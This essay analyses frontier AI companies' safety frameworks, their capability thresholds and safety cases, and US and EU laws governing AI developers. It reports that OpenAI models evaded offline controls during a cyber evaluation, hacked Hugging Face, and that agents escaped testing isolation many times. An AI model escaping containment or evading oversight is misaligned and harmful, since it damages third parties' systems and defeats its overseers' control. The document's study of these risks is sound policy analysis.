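Anthropic's new policy includes a threshold for automated research because AI could speed up AI development so much that every other danger arrives sooner than expected. Under the current wording, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater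 acceleration.

"Twice the rate" means two years of ordinary progress in one. In the policy's example, developers ordinarily use three times as much compute each year and use it three times as efficiently, so the effective scale of their models grows 9-fold (3 × 3) a year. At twice that rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, since chips or experiments might limit progress.

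Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. In April it specified that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to cross the threshold. In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI was greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Each change has a sensible rationale, but a developer that can revise the definition as its models approach the threshold can also use revisions to avoid crossing it.

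Outside reviewers have disagreed with Anthropic's assessments. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) estimated the acceleration at less than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

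According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private version of the report. With the baseline in the policy's example, that would be growth of about 76 times a year instead of 81, and no measurement of AI progress is precise enough to tell the two apart. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards the view that the threshold had not been crossed. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, read METR's findings and Anthropic's policy and thought that it had (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

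On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amendment to its share prospectus, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called that assessment uncertain.

A company that relies on forecasts can act sooner than one that waits for benchmarks, which show that progress has sped up only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

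The declaration fits the theory that a company will be more willing to admit it has crossed a threshold when the consequences are milder. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's own plans at this threshold include ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development and outside review of its risk reports, but no automatic pause. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A single case can't show whether the old policy would have led to an earlier pause or made the company more reluctant to declare the crossing.

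### Grading the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues published the most detailed comparison of these policies, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management principles in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process.

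The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies could improve a good deal by copying one another, but one that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. Nearly all companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, specify a capability at which they would pause development, or search systematically for unknown risks.

These grades assess written policies, and a company may be more or less careful in practice. The grades' usefulness also depends on how well practices from older industries suit AI, and they predate Anthropic's rewrite. Still, the finding about numbers doesn't depend much on the scoring method. In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues also pointed out the lack of explicit numerical risk limits. Anthropic's research threshold does contain a number, but it measures the speed of progress, not the chance of harm.

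### Limits on risk instead of ability

A developer could instead limit the probability of harm. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses this approach. The limit might be that a model must not raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people by more than 1 in 10,000. This is closer to what people care about. A capability threshold covers only one contributor to the probability in Hand's formula, whereas a risk threshold also accounts for how many people would attempt an attack and how well the safeguards work. It would also let outsiders compare companies whose policies now use different adjectives.

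The difficulty is working out the probability. Suppose that 1,000 people a year would like to carry out such an attack and 1 in 100 of them seriously tries. The safeguards stop nine out of ten of those. For anyone who gets past them, the model raises the chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000. The added risk is then

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.0009 = 0.0009

or about 1 in 1,100 a year, which is well above the limit. But all four inputs are invented, and a real developer would have to guess most of them too. If each could be three times too high or too low, the true answer could lie anywhere from about 1 in 90,000 to about 7 in 100. The lower figure would comfortably permit the release and the higher one would make it outrageous.

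A company wanting to release the model could therefore choose defensible inputs that kept it under the limit. Supporters can reply that companies already make these guesses whenever they decide that help is "significant" or safeguards are "sufficient", and that writing the guesses down at least lets others dispute them. Who should choose the limit is also an open question, since most of the people exposed to the risk are not the company's customers or shareholders.

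Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to work out which abilities would be too dangerous, and then rely mainly on capability thresholds for everyday decisions. They think regulators would be the most legitimate bodies to set the limits, and that risk estimates should play a more direct role if they become more reliable. For now, a developer that followed this advice would still have to judge whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, but it would also have to justify the threshold.

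## What must a developer establish before releasing a model or using it internally?

Once a model has crossed a capability threshold, or may have, the developer has to show that its safeguards are good enough for the planned release or internal use. Because nobody can show that the remaining risk is zero, companies and regulators need a standard for how much risk is acceptable, and someone has to decide whether a particular model meets it.

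### Sufficient, justified or acceptable

OpenAI staff collect the evidence in a Safeguards Report. OpenAI requires them to list the plausible ways a planned release could lead to severe harm and to match each one with safeguards. For each safeguard, they choose how to measure its effectiveness and what level it has to reach. The report also includes an estimate of the remaining risk.

Staff might argue, for instance, that malicious users can't get the model to help with an attack, and cite how much effort testers needed to break its defences. Or they might argue that monitors will catch such users before they do too much harm, or that only trustworthy people will have access.

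OpenAI's framework has examples of suitable tests but no passing scores. In practice, a risk is "sufficiently minimised" when the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from several departments, is confident that it is. Company leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or a narrower release, but the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The board can reverse a decision. Outsiders test the safeguards only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and good testers are available.

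Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released, plus any internal model that poses a significantly greater risk of sabotage or runaway AI research than earlier reports covered. Anthropic has to estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits to the world justify it. A large risk could pass this test if the benefits were larger. This test is closer than OpenAI's wording to the legal definition of recklessness, which covers only unjustifiable risks. But Anthropic profits from its releases, and its policy doesn't say how to weigh a benefit such as a faster cure against a possible catastrophe.

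Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each release, but it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors.

Anthropic must commission an external review only when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the published version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge its conclusions. The Trust can ask for a review in other cases. Reviewers see a nearly complete text, can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and publish their comments, ideally within 30 days. The board gets the report after the executives have approved it, and reviewers get it within a week of the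 board, so their criticism can embarrass the company but can't delay its decision.

In the EU, the Safety and Security chapter of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable". Companies that sign the Code normally define tiers for each systemic risk in advance, based on measurable capabilities, and justify those tiers. They must also leave a safety margin, because tests may understate what a model can do, its abilities may improve later, and people may get around the safeguards.

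Suppose a developer decides that a model scoring 60% on some test would be too dangerous to release, and thinks that better prompting could add 10 points and that the test may be off by 5. It would then have to treat 45% as the limit.

A company that finds a risk unacceptable may not go on developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk. The Code also normally requires independent evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already judged safe and for developers who search for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The developer still chooses the tiers and the margin, but it has to send its reasoning to the European Commission's AI Office. (The next section explains the legal force of the Code and of companies' own policies.)

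### Safety cases

Aviation and nuclear power companies use safety cases to set out judgements like these so that others can examine them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

A simple safety case might begin with the claim that releasing a model to the public won't significantly raise the chance of a novice making a biological weapon. The developer argues that an attacker would have to get past a filter and then avoid detection by monitors for long enough to finish. As evidence, the developer reports that testers beat the filter in 1 of 20 attempts and that the monitors missed 1 of 20 staged conversations.

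If those failures are independent, about 1 attempt in 400 gets past both defences. But if whatever fools the filter also hides the conversation from the monitors, 1 in 20 does. A reviewer who sees the argument laid out will know to ask for a test of both defences together. The reviewer might also notice that the case leaves out thieves, who could copy the model's weights and run it without either defence.

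Anthropic takes the same approach in its recommendations for the industry. It asks developers for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, because it doesn't think it can specify in advance which tests and safeguards future models will need. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and would like third parties to judge the arguments eventually. It also notes that if AI models do much of the research behind a safety case, they may be able to manipulate the evidence, a problem aircraft makers don't have.

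OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided model development and use into three stages, which are research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before each move to the next stage, a model must now pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The effect of these reviews will depend on how strong the evidence has to be.

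### Why internal use is a separate decision

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm. When employees start using the model for ordinary work, it leaves isolation and can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk.

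Before using a model internally, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around security restrictions and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. In some tests, staff recreate past sessions with OpenAI's programming assistant to see how the new model behaves. Public release adds far more users, some of them hostile, so OpenAI runs further tests first and brings in outside testers for its most capable models.

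Older criteria applied mostly to release. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards against misuse of a model rated High in biological capability only before external deployment. For a model rated High in cybersecurity capability, it also required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. OpenAI says its newer governance framework, written for Californian and EU rules, covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might circumvent oversight.

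The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face showed the weakness of relying on release criteria. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them offline, then broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had no plans to release the main model involved, so a release test would not have applied to it, however strict.

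Anthropic's reporting rules fill part of this gap. If the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Employees may be using the model during that time.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It did so because of the Hugging Face breach and the early evidence that Astra might be Critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. After the breach, the company had also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for work that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet.

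OpenAI's engineers built a more restricted way to run code, and staff assessed each workload before restarting it. When OpenAI made its announcement, many Astra workloads were still on hold until upgraded environments were ready. OpenAI had also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs produced more evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. Help Net Security reports that monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

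OpenAI said it would slow development of Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's framework arguably required more, because under it the company must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards such a model needs. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but in August 2026 it was still planning the update.

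OpenAI could answer that it had not yet established that Astra was Critical. By the time it had, on 1 September, it was able to publish an account of the safeguards required. But that meant OpenAI decided what Astra had to pass while its release was pending, when a company has the most reason to set an easy test.

The next pause began after a model in training found a gap in its isolation on 20 September and gained limited internet access. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. According to 日本時事新聞, the work stopped two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while it investigated the cause and added blocks at two independent layers.

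In August, OpenAI had told its teams to pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss a serious alert as a false positive within 30 minutes. If that rule applied in September, the teams missed the deadline by about two hours. OpenAI has since built a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That will help if the September delay came from shutting the work down, but not if it came from people deciding whether to do so. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported in October that the company was also ending internet access during frontier training.

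### Three release decisions at Anthropic

Anthropic made three different decisions about its most advanced models in 2026. In April it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. The organisations received access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. On that estimate, keeping the model from the public could give defenders a head start of some months.

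On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. The company explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that it could do so because the model now had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic was now relying on filtering requests for safety, rather than limiting who could use the model as it had in April. Restricting access fails if a trusted organisation misuses the model or lets an intruder in. A filter can fail against anyone with a working jailbreak, and it also blocks some harmless requests.

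The third decision was the pause in general releases that the company announced on 30 November. A developer that knows a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards therefore still has most of the release decision to make.

### When competitors do less

Both companies allow themselves to take less careful competitors into account. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only after rigorously confirming that this has happened. OpenAI must announce the change publicly, ensure that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

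That last condition prevents a spiral in which two companies take turns citing each other, because the less careful one can't use the more careful one as an excuse. But it doesn't prevent the whole industry from settling for only slightly more care than its least careful member takes. Competitors can also influence the outcome less visibly, because the Safety Advisory Group already considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework doesn't repeat the four conditions there.

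Anthropic calls an argument that its models add relatively little to the risk that other AI systems unavoidably pose a "marginal risk analysis". If such an argument is a major factor in a decision to proceed while the industry's overall risk is high, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. In the report, Anthropic must compare itself with its competitors, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

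This procedure is more demanding than OpenAI's, but it restricts the outcome less. The two promises to delay development described in the previous section, which appear in Appendix A of the policy, apply only if Anthropic has a clear lead or every close competitor can make a strong case for safety. Otherwise, if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, without necessarily delaying anything.

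The reasoning behind such clauses is that other developers already offer the same dangerous ability, or soon will, so one more release adds too little risk to justify giving up its benefits.

The claim that others already offer the ability is weakest at the frontier, where it matters most. A company with the most capable model can't point to an equal. It can easily predict that somebody will soon catch up, but that prediction is hard to check. OpenAI's clause at least requires the other release to have already happened.

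Releasing a model can add substantial risk even when equally capable models are already available. Suppose that three companies offer such models, and that each company's safeguards independently fail against a given attacker 10% of the time. The attacker needs only one failure, so the chance of success is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A fourth such company raises it to about 34%. The fourth adds no risk only if one of the first three has no working safeguards, because the attacker can then already get everything they need.

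This calculation applies to misuse, but it doesn't excuse a developer whose own model might escape, because a competitor's carelessness doesn't reduce that danger. Hugging Face would have been no safer in July if another lab had been running equally capable models with worse controls.

A small increase in the probability of a disaster can still be a serious harm. If a release adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance of an event that would kill a million people, the expected loss is 100 lives. The benefits might still justify the release, but someone would have to show that they do.

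The argument also depends on competitors doing the same thing whatever this developer does, but a release can push them to hurry. Every developer that reasons this way also adds to the background risk that the others cite. The argument is strongest when a comparable model is already public without effective safeguards and the danger is misuse. It is much weaker as a reason to be first, or to train a model that the developer may not be able to contain.

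Anthropic's critics object to that kind of race. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. The signatures are evidence of widespread distrust, but they don't establish that any particular safeguard is inadequate.

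Anthropic defends dropping the commitments with the argument from the previous section that one careful developer shouldn't stop while less careful ones continue. But Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen" and describes the change as preparation for it. The company could have prepared by keeping its promise to pause and adding an exception for when a less careful competitor had caught up, much as OpenAI's clause does for safeguards. Instead it dropped the general promise and kept only the narrower ones in Appendix A.

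## What counts as a violation under the laws now in force?

Until 2026, a frontier developer that broke its own safety policy risked little more than embarrassment. Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to seek a fine of up to $1 million from a large developer that does so. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect later. All three laws require companies to keep the promises in their safety frameworks, but largely let them choose what to promise, and none sets a maximum acceptable level of risk. The EU AI Act goes further by requiring developers to reduce systemic risks.

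| Law | Main duties | Applies from | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report incidents | January 2027 | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
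| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same, with 72 hours to report incidents and a yearly independent audit | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep models secure | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher |

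### What the state laws penalise

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large frontier developer breaks the law mainly by failing to publish or submit a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance, failing to report a critical safety incident, or failing to comply with its framework. The New York and Illinois laws follow the same template, and Illinois adds a penalty for failing to commission the required audit.

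The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside testers and the risks of internal use. The developer has to explain how it defines its thresholds and how it reviews its safeguards before a release, but the law doesn't set the thresholds or a minimum standard for the safeguards. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, but it could report an alarming result and still release the model if its framework allowed that.

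SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage), but they only determine which risks the framework must cover. The law comes closest to a standard of care in its opening findings, where the legislature says that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Those findings explain the law's purpose and don't create a duty.

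The penalties and reporting rules also have gaps. Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue must report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the penalty section applies only to large developers. About every three months, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer that made no assessment would have nothing to send, although it might be failing to follow its own framework.

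The definition of a critical safety incident is the narrowest part. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

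The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 caused no known injuries, so only the provision on deception could plausibly have applied. The breach fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law, which it had once opposed, to models still in training or evaluation. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor those models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

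A law this modest can be defended because outsiders can compare published frameworks and check a release against them, which they couldn't do when companies kept their policies private or could drop them without explanation. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing catastrophic risks if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. This protection matters because outsiders would not see most departures from a framework.

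### The European duty to reduce risk

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to "assess and mitigate" that risk. A company can therefore violate the Act while following its own policy, if the policy leaves too much risk in place. The Act doesn't set a numerical limit, so the Commission has to judge how much risk is too much.

The Code of Practice, under which signatories agree to keep the remaining risk "acceptable", is voluntary. Signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign has to show this to the Commission by other adequate means. Breaking the Code is not in itself an offence, but a signatory that breaks it loses its easiest way to show compliance.

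The Commission can fine a developer that infringes the Act "intentionally or negligently", which adds a fault standard to a system that otherwise relies on thresholds and paperwork. It can also demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

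These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply, so a case opened in August 2026 could easily run into 2027. Until the Commission has decided some cases, developers won't know how much mitigation the Act requires.

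### The stricter standards that California and New York dropped

SB 53 was California's second attempt to regulate the largest AI companies, as O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) recounts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024. That bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties from a weapon built with a model's help. It would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. If a violation caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model.

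Supporters, led by the state senator Scott Wiener, argued that the leading companies had already promised to test for these dangers and that the bill would hold them to that promise. They also said that people injured by a careless developer could already sue under tort law, so a duty of reasonable care was not new. Opponents included OpenAI, which wanted federal rules instead, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Critics argued that developers couldn't know beforehand what a court would consider reasonable, and that a developer who published a model's weights would be held responsible for what other people did with them.

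Newsom gave different reasons for vetoing SB 1047. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, that it could give the public a false sense of security, and that it applied stringent standards even to basic uses of a large model. A year later he signed SB 53. That law uses a compute threshold of the same size, so his objection about small models applies equally to it and can't explain why he signed one bill and vetoed the other. His complaint about stringent standards can explain the difference, since SB 53 imposes hardly any.

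According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, and New York soon followed it. The version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature first passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

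The sponsors defended the ban by arguing that a company shouldn't be free to release a model it has found to be dangerous in its own tests. Industry groups replied that "unreasonable" was too vague to follow and that a developer can't foresee everything its users will do. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced most of the text with California's template, removed the ban and cut the fines by 90%. Hochul presented the result as a common benchmark for the two states.

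The industry was right that the limit was vague, but the amendments left developers to decide how much risk is acceptable instead of setting a clearer limit.

### The incentive to promise little

A company violates SB 53 if its framework promises ten outside tests of every new model and it skips one because it is short of time. A competitor that promises only one test and runs it has complied, although it knows far less about its model. Because each extra promise is another possible violation, a company's lawyers have a reason to remove promises or add phrases such as "where appropriate".

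A developer can also weaken a framework it has already published. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change within 30 days, along with a justification, but doesn't require the justification to be good. On a literal reading, the developer could release a model under the weaker framework and publish the change a few weeks later.

The fine is unlikely to drive this behaviour, because it is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company large enough to face it. An official finding that a company broke its own safety rules could cost much more, because customers, investors and people suing the company could all use it. Companies still have reasons to promise something, since some of the same people reward strict frameworks and the EU demands more than California does, but the state laws add no pressure to promise more.

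### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53, in February 2026, concerned this kind of promise. OpenAI had classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. The company's Preparedness Framework called for models at that level to have safeguards against their own misbehaviour, such as deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported both sides' arguments in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

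OpenAI replied that Midas had misread the framework. In the safety report that came with the model, OpenAI had written that these safeguards were necessary only when High cybersecurity capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. The company believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, so it didn't think the requirement applied. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the safety report was meant to clarify it.

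Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that anything needed clarifying, saying, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me." The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists Encode as one of the sources of SB 53. Midas argued that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release.

Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Midas pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

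OpenAI treated its two uncertainties differently. It couldn't prove that the model was High in cybersecurity, but it assumed so as a precaution. It also couldn't definitively rule out long-range autonomy, but it assumed that the model lacked it and so avoided the extra safeguards. OpenAI may well have been right about the model, but its framework would have offered more protection if the company had used the same burden of proof for both.

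SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. It excuses misleading statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for departing from a framework. A court would therefore have to decide what the framework required in February, and might give little weight to a clarification that OpenAI published with the model. If the court accepted OpenAI's reading, it would then have to decide whether proxy tests were enough.

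It's possible that no court will ever do this, because only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but wouldn't confirm or deny any investigation. Later that month, Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office was "beefing up" its AI expertise through a new oversight programme, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

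### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI designated its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 as the framework that SB 53 requires. The company says its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

The newer framework is weaker in only some respects. It adds manipulation and loss of control, and uses California's lower threshold for severe harm. Its highest cybersecurity tier is worded almost exactly like the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework. It also commits OpenAI not to release a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless further safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk.

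But OpenAI hedged many of the commitments. It estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and "may" consult outside experts. It calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory" and gives no tiers at all for manipulation. Most importantly, it doesn't attach particular safeguards to each tier. It says it will adapt its safeguards to the model and release "as appropriate". Midas could accuse OpenAI of skipping a required safeguard in February because the Preparedness Framework linked that safeguard to a capability level. An outsider with only the newer framework would find it much harder to identify a similar violation.

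If OpenAI now broke a promise in the Preparedness Framework, it could argue that SB 53 doesn't require it to follow that document. California might still be able to treat the promise as a misleading statement about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk, but OpenAI could then use the good-faith excuse. Whether or not OpenAI intended this, its strictest commitments are in the document that is hardest to enforce.

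Even the softer document soon led to a dispute. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that Midas alleged in September that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, then GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a risk tier for any of the four categories. It had instead assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident of its compliance.

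The text supports arguments on both sides. OpenAI could say that it promised to use tiers only where practicable, and never to publish them. But OpenAI also says in the framework that it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting a risk, and publishes details of its assessments when it launches a model. SB 53 separately requires a summary of the assessments made under the framework. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, it should have published a summary. If it did not assess Astra for this risk, it would have to explain why an assessment was impracticable for a model released weeks after other OpenAI models had escaped from a test.

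### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta eventually sued OpenAI, but over the Hugging Face breach. His office opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It filed suit on 16 November. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, which are much older than SB 53.

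California alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

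These are still allegations. But if OpenAI knew of a serious danger and went ahead without adequate precautions, its conduct would be close to the legal definition of recklessness. SB 53 penalises a company for departing from its framework or misleading the public, but not for the dangerous conduct itself, so a state that wants to punish that conduct has to use other laws.

### What an Illinois auditor will check

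Midas had to work from public documents. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require the large developers it covers to give an independent auditor access to unredacted documents every year. Latham & Watkins says California and New York have no equivalent requirement. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety.

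The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the law on frameworks. That section requires the developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor's report must describe any material departures and the reasons for them. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send the redacted copy to the state. State officials are entitled to see the report on request, but only with the redactions.

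An audit could have helped settle the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. The auditor could have read OpenAI's internal test results, asked staff how they had understood the framework before the release, and reported any departure from it. But the law calls for auditors to recommend improvements only to how a company ensures compliance. An auditor who thought a company's thresholds were far too high, or its safeguards too weak, would still have to pass the company if it had followed its framework.

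## When could the US government stop a model under proposed federal law?

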